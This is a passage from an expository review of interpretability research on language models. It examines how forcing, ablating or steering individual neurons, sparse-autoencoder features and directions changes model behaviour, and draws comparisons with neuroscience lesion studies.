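When the push stopped partway through a reply, the arithmetic mostly returned to normal but the Chinese usually continued. The neuron did not need to stay active because a model tends to continue in the language of the text so far. Liu confirmed this by giving the model an opening in the new language without changing the neuron's activity. The model continued in that language on 11 of 12 prompts, but used it on none when the opening was in English.

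Forcing the language neuron produces Chinese text, the most obvious effect of a request for Chinese. But its effect probably depends on context differently than a request's would. A request for Chinese would normally have to compete with an instruction to answer only in English, whereas the forced neuron overrode that instruction on every prompt. The control is impressive, but this difference counts against treating the forced neuron as equivalent to a request.

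### Why a gradient can miss a switch

A gradient score estimates how much a tiny change in a neuron would alter the output. One calculation can score every neuron, which is much faster than testing each one directly. However, the score ranked the arithmetic switch last in a pool of 61 neurons, and it placed the language switch in the bottom few per cent.

The ten-unit toy case shows how this can happen. With the other nine units silent, raising one unit from 0 to 0.1 changes nothing, so its gradient is zero, even though raising it to 5 produces the behaviour. A neuron that acts only beyond a threshold can look irrelevant to any method based only on small changes. Liu adds that, within a layer, gradient scores tend to be higher for neurons with a long v, which also collapse the output at the smallest doses.

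Yet gradients helped to find the capital neuron, probably because attribution and stimulation measure different things. Arora and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the neuron's actual activation to estimate how much it contributed to the answer on that prompt. A neuron that is nearly inactive while the model reads an English prompt contributes almost nothing to the English reply, so it should get a low score, even if activating it strongly enough would switch the reply to Chinese.

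Gradients can also misestimate the size of an effect. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* used a gradient to predict that copying activations from the San Francisco question would raise Sacramento's logit by 7.70 relative to Austin's. The actual increase was 5.71. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, and copying a whole activation can be a large change.

Liu's criticism applies only to gradients measured at a single point, not to methods that average over a range of activations, such as the one Dai and colleagues used on BERT. That method would probably also miss the arithmetic switch, because it never raises a neuron above its normal value. Measuring how the gradient changes ranked the switch first among the 61 neurons, but in a scan of 200 neurons in a Qwen model, the same measure picked out neurons that had no effect when pushed. Liu instead finds candidates by comparing activations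 on contrasting prompts, then pushes each one to test its effect.

### A dial for buying and selling

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, looked for one neuron in each of five open models that could make the model more or less inclined to buy stocks. They used gradients only to narrow down the candidates, then chose among them by measuring how well each one controlled this inclination.

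For each of 427 companies, they gave the model equal amounts of matched good and bad news and made it choose "buy" or "sell". They measured its overall bias as

bias = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

which runs from −1 for a model that always sells to +1 for one that always buys. Without intervention, Qwen3-8B scored 0.575, which means it chose "buy" on about 79% of trials.

Park and colleagues added a constant to one neuron's activation at every token in the prompt and the reply. To choose the neuron, they used half of the companies to work out which constants should produce a given set of biases, then checked those constants on the other half. With the best neuron in Qwen3-8B, the biases differed from their targets by only about 0.04. Subtracting 11.44 from that neuron's activation brought the bias almost to zero and changed 29.6% of the model's decisions.

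As the constant increased, the bias moved steadily toward buying in three of the five models and toward selling in the other two. Changing the constant could move four models almost all the way from always selling to always buying, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 had a narrower range.

The chosen neuron in Qwen3-8B isn't unique. The next four candidates missed their targets by 0.05 to 0.11, and three of them covered the full range from −1 to +1. Park and colleagues selected neurons for their influence, without examining what normally activates them. Most experiments on single units start with a neuron that responds selectively to something, then test whether it has an effect. This experiment establishes the effect but doesn't show whether the neuron ordinarily has anything to do with investment.

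The neuron's effect extends beyond the choice of a single word. When Qwen3-8B acted as a research assistant that could search transcripts of company earnings calls, turning the neuron towards selling made the model search for bad news more often, choose more negative passages to read and write a more negative report. Scores on seven tests of general and financial skills changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points, and no decline was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But those tests used settings with a bias between −0.3 and +0.3, so they don't show whether settings with a stronger bias would harm these skills.

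The constant needed to make Qwen3-8B neutral also depended on the task. It was −11.44 for the simple buy-or-sell choice and −34.42 for the research task. No single setting of the neuron therefore corresponds to "neutral about investment", and Park and colleagues warn that a new task may require a new setting or even a different neuron.

Another experiment compared the neuron with a written instruction to be pessimistic. The team adjusted the neuron until both had the same effect on a short text, then added unrelated material until the text was about 16,000 tokens long. The instruction's effect gradually faded, while the neuron's stayed steady. The team presents this as an advantage, and it is one for someone who wants reliable control. The result also shows that the two were equivalent only in the context where the team had matched them. The code adds the constant again at every token, while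 the instruction appears once and its influence is diluted by the text that follows.

### What counts as a sufficient set

Some researchers look for the smallest set of units that can hold an answer in place. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, call a set sufficient for a prompt if fixing its units at chosen values keeps the model's output the same on at least 90% of slightly edited versions of that prompt:

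P(original output | do(units = chosen values), edited prompt) ≥ 0.9

The edits included neutral openings such as "Note that". To find a set, the method adds units one at a time, starting with those that contribute most to the output. It keeps each unit that makes the output more stable and stops once the output remains stable under 90% of the edits. It then drops any unnecessary units.

In Gemma-2-2B, these sets averaged 1.53 units for judging the sentiment of film reviews and 2.82 for completing factual statements, and fixing them preserved the output in about 92% of cases. Fixing the three units with the highest attribution scores preserved it in only 46% to 48%. Attribution scores are evidently a poor guide to which units can preserve the output.

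The small sets are less remarkable for two reasons. First, Yu and colleagues fixed each unit at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, which is very high. They chose 6.5 because it worked well in trials, and they accept that too high a multiple would show little more than the output each unit favours by itself. The comparison units also had multiples tuned for best performance, so the size of the multiple alone doesn't explain the difference between the methods. Second, the units come from a replacement model, not from Gemma itself. This model was trained to imitate parts of Gemma using units that each tend to represent one thing, so its units are closer to features than to neurons. One or two of them may correspond to many of Gemma's neurons.

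An edited film review usually keeps its sentiment, so this test leaves the concept in the prompt, as do the tests that silence nearly all of a model's neurons. It therefore doesn't show that the units would produce the answer from an unrelated prompt.

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues used four Chinese prompts to identify units that sustain Chinese output, then fixed those units while the model completed English prompts. The model wrote Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% when they fixed the units with the highest attribution scores instead. Asking for Chinese in the prompt worked only 60.4% of the time. This is good evidence that a few units in the replacement model can trigger a change of language without any cue in the text.

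### Neurons selective for a language

To control a model's language through its neurons, researchers usually find the neurons most specific to a language, often a large set, and change them all together. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested this under realistic conditions, with prompts that named the language to use and models trained to follow instructions. On average, the intervention reduced output in the wrong language by 0.83% and improved task performance by 0.1%. The effects varied between models and tasks.

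Xie and colleagues give two reasons for the small effects. First, the intervention made words in the target language more likely, but often not likely enough to become the model's first choice. For example, if it raises the probability of the best German word from 10% to 30% while an English word stays at 40%, a model that always picks the most likely word still writes English. Second, the intervention changed the content of the replies as well as their language, which may explain why performance barely improved.

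Other studies found much stronger control over the output language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that adding to the activations of language-specific neurons can determine which language a model writes in, although the quality of the resulting text needs more testing. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that amplification could steer output towards nearly all the languages tested, but generally worsened performance on tasks in other languages. The conflict with Xie and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because an intervention has few errors left to correct if the prompt already names the language and the model usually complies.

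Making a model write in a language does not necessarily make it more capable in that language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found no significant improvement on practical tasks from activating language-specific neurons or training them further.

The neurons are not exclusive to one language either, though they are selective. *CRANE* (2026) silenced sets of them in a Llama 2 model and looked for sets that harmed the target language more than any other. Its measure therefore allows for some damage to other languages.

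Even the finding that a set of neurons matters can depend on how much their activations are changed. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), some English-specific neurons had an average activation close to zero when the model read English. Setting them to zero therefore barely changed their activations and did no detectable damage to the model's English. Setting the same neurons to their average value for other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, produced the full effect.

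## What removing a neuron shows when the rest can compensate

Someone who had only set the English-specific neurons to zero would have wrongly concluded that they do nothing. Removal experiments often lead to this mistake because a unit can matter even when removing it has no visible effect. The experimenter may have barely changed the unit, or the rest of the system may have compensated. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a unit carried a concept because a related behaviour failed after its removal. The removal may instead have disturbed something else the behaviour depends on, or damaged the whole system. Incomplete removal misled researchers about the Mauthner cell for decades, but complete removal can also be misleading.

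### Silenced for a while or gone for good

Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard discovered by accident that silencing a brain area temporarily and destroying it permanently can have different effects. The team was studying rats that had learned to press a lever in a particular pattern. When the researchers temporarily shut off neurons in a part of the motor cortex involved in paw movement, using the drug muscimol, the rats could no longer do the task. This suggested that the task needs those neurons. Then an injection damaged one rat's motor cortex, and Ölveczky used a toxin to destroy that part of it permanently. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, a news report on the results that Otchy, Ölveczky and colleagues published in 2015, says that the team found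 the same difference in more rats. Disrupting the area with light also impaired the task.

The team then studied Nif, a zebra finch brain region that connects to neurons crucial to singing. Finches can still sing after permanently losing Nif, but when the team temporarily shut it off with muscimol, their songs lost their structure. Ölveczky suggests that a sudden change in one region disturbs connected regions, including some that the behaviour does depend on. This is a form of diaschisis, described in the first section, caused here by a drug instead of an injury.

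The researchers concluded that the rats' motor cortex had never been involved in the lever pressing, because a brain can't switch a skill to another circuit without practice. That may be too strong. Relearning is unlikely during ten days without practice, but the remaining circuits could have adjusted to the missing input in that time. The lesion shows that motor cortex is not necessary for performing the learned skill, but it is weaker evidence that motor cortex contributed nothing while it was intact.

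### Locating a pole and detecting one

Testing an animal for several days after a lesion helps separate lasting losses from temporary ones. Ryan, Laughton and colleagues (2022), in *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*, did this in mice with only one untrimmed whisker. They used a laser to destroy that whisker's column in barrel cortex and parts of the neighbouring columns, about 12,300 neurons in all.

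One group of mice had learned to lick when a pole appeared in a near position and to hold back when it appeared in a far one. Two other groups only had to report whether a pole was within reach, and one of these did a harder version of the task, with a delay and a choice between two spouts. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, averaged over seven mice per group.

| Task | Before the lesion | First session after | Later |
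|---|---|---|---|
| locating the pole | 74.4 | 62.4 | 60.3 in the third session |
| detecting the pole | 87.4 | 82.5 | recovered by the second session |
| detecting the pole, harder version | 73.9 | 69.8 | 77.7 in the second session |

The mice that had to locate the pole still touched it about as often and as hard as before, so the lesion had not simply weakened their whisking. Lesions of similar size in visual areas had no effect. After the barrel-cortex lesion, the mice licked at the far pole on 70% of trials, up from 29%, as if any touch were now a reason to lick. Ryan and colleagues then moved the far position out of reach, so that licking after any touch was correct, and the same mice immediately got 88.9% of trials right. They could still feel the pole and knew how to earn a drink, but were much worse at telling where the pole was.

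The column is therefore necessary in context for locating the pole, and at most briefly necessary for detecting it. Ryan and colleagues call the loss permanent, but they followed it for only three sessions before changing the task. The experiment also can't show that any cell in the column represents location, because signals about location might only pass through the column.

In 2020, Peron and colleagues reported that much smaller lesions in the same area, of tens of neurons, did not affect behaviour. But those mice were detecting touch, which Ryan and colleagues found mice can soon do again after losing the whole column, so the result doesn't show that such small groups don't matter. The smaller lesions would have been far more informative in mice that had to locate the pole. Only about 10% of the cells in the upper layers respond robustly to touch, so Ryan and colleagues think that several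 hundred neurons might be critical for that task.

These lesion results contrast with the stimulation experiments in the same area, where mice often noticed the activation of a couple of dozen cells. Ryan and colleagues point out that the cortex may amplify added activity, so such experiments don't show that natural touch relies on so few cells. They cite an even larger mismatch in a part of the cortex that helps control the tongue. Activating about 10 neurons there can change the direction in which a mouse licks, but silencing neurons has no effect unless it reaches hundreds of thousands of them.

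### Silencing fewer cells and losing more

Silencing a small, specific group of cells can impair recall even when damage to the whole area does not. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) reviews experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Lesions and broad silencing of this area often impaired memory formation but not recall. Yet recall suffered when experimenters silenced only the 6% to 9% of its cells that had been active during learning. Silencing a similar share of randomly chosen active cells had no such effect.

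This would be impossible if each cell simply added its share to the memory, since silencing the whole area also silences those few cells. One possible explanation is that other regions can support recall when the dentate gyrus is completely off, while a partly silenced dentate gyrus still sends out incomplete or wrong signals.

Silencing some cells can also activate others. In another part of the hippocampus, researchers labelled the 6% of cells that were active while mice were in a place where they received cocaine. When the researchers silenced these cells, others that had been quiet became active, and the mice later lost their preference for the place. The newly active cells may explain that change better than the loss of the silenced ones. Denny and colleagues recommend asking *under what conditions* an area is necessary, since the answer depends on how many cells the experimenter silences,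 for how long, and at what stage of learning or recall.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Artificial networks avoid some of these difficulties, because a researcher can remove exactly one neuron and put it back afterwards. But the result can depend on the value that replaces the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on some prompt, and the neuron adds half of its activation to the right answer's lead over the runner-up. The rest of the model lowers that lead by 2.4, so the right answer leads by 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. The neuron's activation is also close to 6 on most other prompts, with an average of 5.8.

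| Replacement | Activation | Lead of the right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0.6 | right |
| zero | 0 | −2.4 | wrong |
| average over many prompts | 5.8 | 0.5 | right |
| value from prompt A | 6.4 | 0.8 | right |
| value from prompt B | 4.4 | −0.2 | wrong |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look indispensable, even though mean ablation makes it look irrelevant. Both results are correct. The model depends on the neuron's activation being near 6, but the activation is near 6 on almost every prompt, so it carries little information about this prompt. Zero ablation can therefore mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the neuron carries a concept, because it also removes the constant part of the activation.

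Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another prompt, so the neuron keeps a value that really occurs. But as the last two rows show, the result can depend on which prompt the researcher picks. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 alternative prompts in *The Hydra Effect*, and still found large differences between them.

The choice of ablation method seems to matter less for large sets of components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared zero and mean ablation on circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. The accuracy losses from the two methods had correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. The peculiarities of individual components may average out across a circuit, which can't happen with a single neuron like the one in the table.

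### How later layers make up for a loss

Even a well-chosen replacement can hide what a component does, because later layers respond to the change. Most of the research on this concerns attention, which each layer carries out with several separate *heads*. A head's *direct effect* is what it adds to the right token's logit by itself, with everything after it held fixed. If a researcher removes a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, something later in the model has restored 0.3. Researchers call this *self-repair*:

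self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, using prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which tend to lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest when the removed layer was in the middle of the network. There, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so the final output changed by less than a third of what the removed layer normally adds.

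Dropout, a training method that made image classifiers less dependent on single units, cannot explain this model's ability to compensate, because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can cope with such losses, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, with a million tokens for many of the models. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and removing the head improved the prediction. They concluded that no single percentage could summarise these results. The 70% figure is therefore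 best read as an average for certain layers of one model on one kind of prompt.

Some of the repair comes from rescaling and doesn't require any other component to compensate. Before scoring tokens, the model rescales the residual stream according to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they consider the figure rough. Zero ablation can exaggerate this effect. They tested one head whose removal could trigger no other kind of repair, and setting its output to zero sometimes *raised* the right token's logit.

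### A backup or a released brake

Removing a component can appear to trigger repair even when no dormant backup switches on. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the right token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, so together they add 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like 0.7 of repair because the head had been adding 1.

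Rushing and Nanda found many neurons of this kind in the last feed-forward layer. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neuron that compensated most varied with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that removing a component completely can't distinguish a backup from a brake. A backup should do nothing until the loss reaches some level and then switch on, whereas a brake should ease off in proportion to the loss. Telling them apart requires testing several doses, so Ahmad and colleagues developed the λ scale described in the first section, where +1 is a neuron's normal activation and −1 is its activation on the opposite statement.

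They first looked for neurons that support a model's verdict on whether a statement is true. In each of four models, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of that support. In Llama-3-8B it was a single neuron, and moving it from +1 to −1 cut the model's preference for the right verdict, summed over a true statement and its false partner, from 7.78 to 3.67 logits. The model still preferred the right verdict on average, so the neuron contributes a lot to the judgement but isn't necessary for it.

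Next, they measured how the contributions of 81 later units and directions changed as they varied the dose. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the main neuron, and γ is the slope. For example, a later neuron with an own contribution of 0.1 and a slope of −0.3 would contribute 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 in the intact model, working against the right verdict. It would contribute 0.1 at the midpoint and 0.4 when the main neuron is fully reversed. Someone who compared only the first and last values would think that a backup had started compensating for the main neuron. Of the 68 slopes, 52 were negative, and the other 16 belonged to units and directions that reinforce the main neuron.

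Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence only partly supports this. Most of their work concerned one task, and they chose units and directions that favour or oppose words such as "true" and "false". They also tested ten attention heads in a small, old model on a different task, and seven followed the rule. Where the straight lines fit, they are good evidence against a dormant switch, at least for doses within the natural range.

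Similar corrections seem to happen all the time. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer just before it, on almost any text. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that contribution, the next layer could instead add something in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that the effect seen after removal may have a separate cause.

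### Less repair in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) tests whether self-repair changes with a model's size. It uses six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some attention heads find this name in the prompt and raise its logit, while others, called copy-suppression heads, lower it.

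In every model, the team removed the first kind of head until this directly reduced Mary's lead over John by 0.5 logits, then measured how much of that reduction reached the output.

| | Smallest model (410 million parameters) | Largest model (12 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| direct loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| restored by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| loss at the output | none (a gain of about 0.05) | about 0.38 |
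| normal effect of copy-suppression heads | −1.1 | −0.2 |

The smallest model made up for slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest made up for only about a quarter of it. The last row helps explain much of the difference. The suppressing heads subtract a lot in the smallest model and little in the largest, so the smallest has more to regain when they subtract less. Other heads also compensated less as the models grew.

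In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, the team split the repair by source. Removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and larger contributions from other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for the final rescaling.

An ablation that seems harmless in a small model may therefore damage a larger one. But the experiments covered only one task, and the trend may not continue in models above 12 billion parameters.

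### Removing one thing after another

True backups can still exist, but removing one component at a time can't reveal them. Suppose component A adds 4 to a sum, and the behaviour occurs only if the sum is at least 3. Component B adds nothing while A is working but adds 4 when A is gone. Removing either one alone leaves the sum unchanged, so the behaviour stops only when both are removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this idea into a search method. The experimenter removes the main components, then ranks all the others by how much the effect of removing each one has grown. In the example, removing B would go from having no effect to eliminating the behaviour. On the task with Mary and John, the method found the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented. It also gave useful results in eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

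*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the components that handle animacy, the distinction between living beings and inanimate things. After removing the circuit they had identified, the researchers repeated the search on the rest of the model and found no strong, compact replacement. They could have missed a replacement spread thinly over many components.

Removing many components together can also hide their effects. If one unit adds 3 to an answer and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone would change the answer by 3. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) guards against this when it divides a model's parameters into components. It requires the output to stay the same under many partial removals of the supposedly unimportant components, including combinations chosen to change the output as much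 as possible. A similar check would strengthen the experiments that silence nearly all of a model's neurons at once.

### When removal damages everything

In some language models, setting one particular parameter to zero ruins the output in general. Researchers call such parameters *super weights*, and each is an even smaller part of the model than a neuron. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they are critical in two OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In two models, removing the parameters of greatest magnitude had no effect, so super weights are not simply the largest parameters.

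A super weight would pass a necessity test for any concept, because without it the model can't name the capital of Texas, do sums or write a sensible sentence. A test of whether a unit carries a particular concept therefore has to include behaviours that should survive the unit's removal. Zhou and colleagues did this with their bed unit by measuring the damage to each class of picture separately.

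It is also hard to predict which neurons a model can do without. A 2026 audit tested several ways of ranking neurons by importance. It set neurons to zero in five language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. Attribution scores identified dispensable neurons much better than the neurons' activity or the size of their weights did. Some of the most consistent rankings were among the worst at predicting what removal would do.

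Most removals damage more than one concept but not everything, because many neurons respond to several things. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured this in a version of GPT-2 that sorts short texts by emotion. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in a layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. For each of six emotions, they set to zero the 30% of neurons most active for that emotion. Accuracy on that emotion fell by 59 to 88 percentage points, and average accuracy on the others fell by 1 to 30.

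To reduce this side effect, they developed NeuronLens, which sets a neuron to zero only when its activation lies in the range typical of the target concept. They had noticed that a neuron's activations for one concept tend to form a bell curve, and that different concepts often have different curves. The range extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the concept's average, which covers about 98.8% of its activations. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on sports news and 4 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The range for sports would run from 1 to 3, so setting the neuron to zero only within it would remove almost all of its activity on sports news and leave almost all of its activity on business news.

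Across several models and sets of text, this method did about as much damage to the target concept as ordinary zeroing and reduced damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points. It can't help where the curves overlap, and for some neurons they overlapped completely.

Haider and colleagues argue that activation ranges, rather than neurons, are the basic unit for interpreting a model. But their method would spare other concepts somewhat in any case, because it changes fewer activations when the text is about something else. The improvement shows that the ranges are selective enough to be used to distinguish many concepts, but not what any one neuron contributes, because the main experiments applied the method to 30% to 50% of the neurons at once.

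## Steering a concept direction instead of a single neuron

Many neurons respond to several things, and a concept can depend on many neurons. Researchers who want to control a single concept therefore often change a *direction*, a pattern across many units treated as one vector. *Steering* means doing this while a model runs to change its output. In the best-known case, from 2024, steering led a chatbot to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

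### More concepts than neurons

A language model represents far more concepts than it has neurons in any one layer. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, it does this by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts' directions are almost at right angles to one another.

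Suppose a layer has two neurons. The direction for "bridge" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "poem" is (0.8, −0.6), where the first number is for neuron 1 and the second is for neuron 2. Later layers measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the concept's number for that neuron and adding the results.

| Intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Bridge reading | Poem reading |
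|---|---|---|---|---|
| add the bridge direction | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1 | 0 |
| raise neuron 1 by 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| raise neuron 2 by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.8 | −0.6 |

Adding the bridge direction changes both neurons but doesn't change the reading for the poem concept, while changing either neuron alone changes the readings for both concepts. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, adding a direction of the same length spread evenly across them would change each neuron by only 0.01, so the intervention would be hard to see in any single neuron.

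Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, so a third concept would have to overlap with at least one of the others. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they are identical. A model could therefore use many more than 10,000 directions with little interference, as long as few of the concepts are present at once. But each neuron then takes part in many concepts, which is a problem for experimenters. They would face the same problem with a human concept cell that fires for two different actresses.

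### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

Nothing in a model labels its directions, so researchers have to find them. One common tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here x is the model's state at one token, and f is how active each direction d is. The autoencoder learns b, c, d and e during training. If each d has length 1, training minimises

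(length of the error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where the error is the difference between x and the sum. The first term rewards accuracy. The second makes every active direction costly, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. Each entry in the list is a *feature*. The training involves no list of concepts, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, usually from the text that activates it most.

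Forcing a feature from f to a changes the state by (a − f)d, just as forcing a neuron from h to a changes it by (a − h)v. Unlike v, which is part of the model, d comes from a second network that only approximates the model.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest had about 34 million features, but 65% of them never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at once, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the residual stream at that point.

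Most of these features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample of features from the smallest autoencoder, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Random features were also easier to interpret than random neurons, at least when another Claude model interpreted them.

Features can still respond to several concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) listed the 80 most active neurons in a Gemma model for each of four parts of speech. About 38% were on all four lists. The overlap fell to about 18% for features from an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and fell further with a larger autoencoder.

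Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept without harming others. When they weakened each activation according to how typical it was of the target concept, intervening on features was more precise than intervening on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the most active features or neurons to zero, features gave more precise results in only 19 of 40. Switching from neurons to features therefore helped little unless the intervention was selective.

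### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It was the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. It responded more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

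The team then *clamped* the feature, holding it at a fixed value while the model ran. When they set it to ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic publicly described the feature as a "specific combination of neurons", but the clamp acted on the residual stream and did not switch on a particular set of feed-forward neurons.

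The clamp plausibly caused the strange reply by overwhelming whatever the stream normally carries when the model answers a question about itself. The clamp was presumably applied at every token, whereas in ordinary text the feature is strongly active only around references to the bridge. A push this large also turns the stream much further towards the feature's direction than any text in the sample did, according to the dose formula from the section on language-model neurons.

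When a user mentions the bridge, a chatbot normally talks about it, perhaps its colour or history, and still describes itself as an AI. Forcing the feature made the chatbot claim to be the bridge, an effect that is clearly related to the concept but differs from the normal one in kind as well as size. A test of equivalence would set the feature to the value it takes when a user mentions the bridge, but in a conversation about something else, and compare the replies with those that follow a real mention.

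*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations. But Anthropic's own scoring rated a typical text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge. The critique compares the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that weak activations matter less because the largest ones most influence the model's behavior. That may be true, but clamping the feature at ten times its maximum can't show what it does at the low levels where it is usually active.

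Some of the team's other examples look more like the concept's normal effect. One feature responds to code that adds numbers. The team clamped it at five times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum, as it should if the code contained a plus sign. Another feature responds to errors in code. When the team clamped it at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code.

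Setting the same feature to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. A negative value is even less natural, because the autoencoder's ReLU never lets a feature go below zero. All these examples were selected and reported without success rates, so they show that such effects can happen but not how often.

### Side effects of steering against bias

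Steering one feature can also affect its neighbours. Anthropic found features for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, two other San Francisco landmarks, close to the bridge feature. Suppose a neighbour's direction overlaps with the bridge's by 0.1 and both features have the same maximum. At its maximum, the bridge feature moves the stream along the neighbour's direction by a tenth of the neighbour's maximum. At ten times its maximum, it moves the stream by the neighbour's full maximum. An overlap that has little effect in ordinary use can therefore have a large effect under strong steering.

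Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering could make Claude 3 Sonnet less socially biased. For one prompt, the researchers asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "she" and some with "he" (Durmus et al., 2024, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*). The researchers then changed features, including one for awareness of gender bias.

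The study covered 29 features related to social bias, according to *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary by the education site DAIR.AI. Steering a single feature sometimes had effects beyond the intended target. For example, a feature for neutrality lowered bias in nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the same study less favourably, saying that steering reduced bias but worsened performance. Both accounts could be right if the drop in performance depended on which feature the team steered or how strongly they steered it.

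Siddique, Khalid and colleagues also steered against bias without an autoencoder in a later paper, *Shifting Perspectives*. They used part of BBQ, a standard set of questions, to compute eight directions, each for one type of bias, such as age or race. Steering with these directions improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test and only 1% on a third, so a direction that lowers bias by one measure may do little by another.

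### A few dozen neurons against one direction

Steering along a feature or other direction changes thousands of neurons at once, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a small set of neurons could have the same effect. The "neurons" in this paper are the individual numbers that attention heads output, not feed-forward neurons.

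Ernst and colleagues used 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list. A model given ten solved examples usually infers the task, but the word "France" alone doesn't indicate that the answer should be "Paris". The researchers tried to replace the examples with an intervention.

For each neuron, they calculated

typical change = average activation with examples − average activation without

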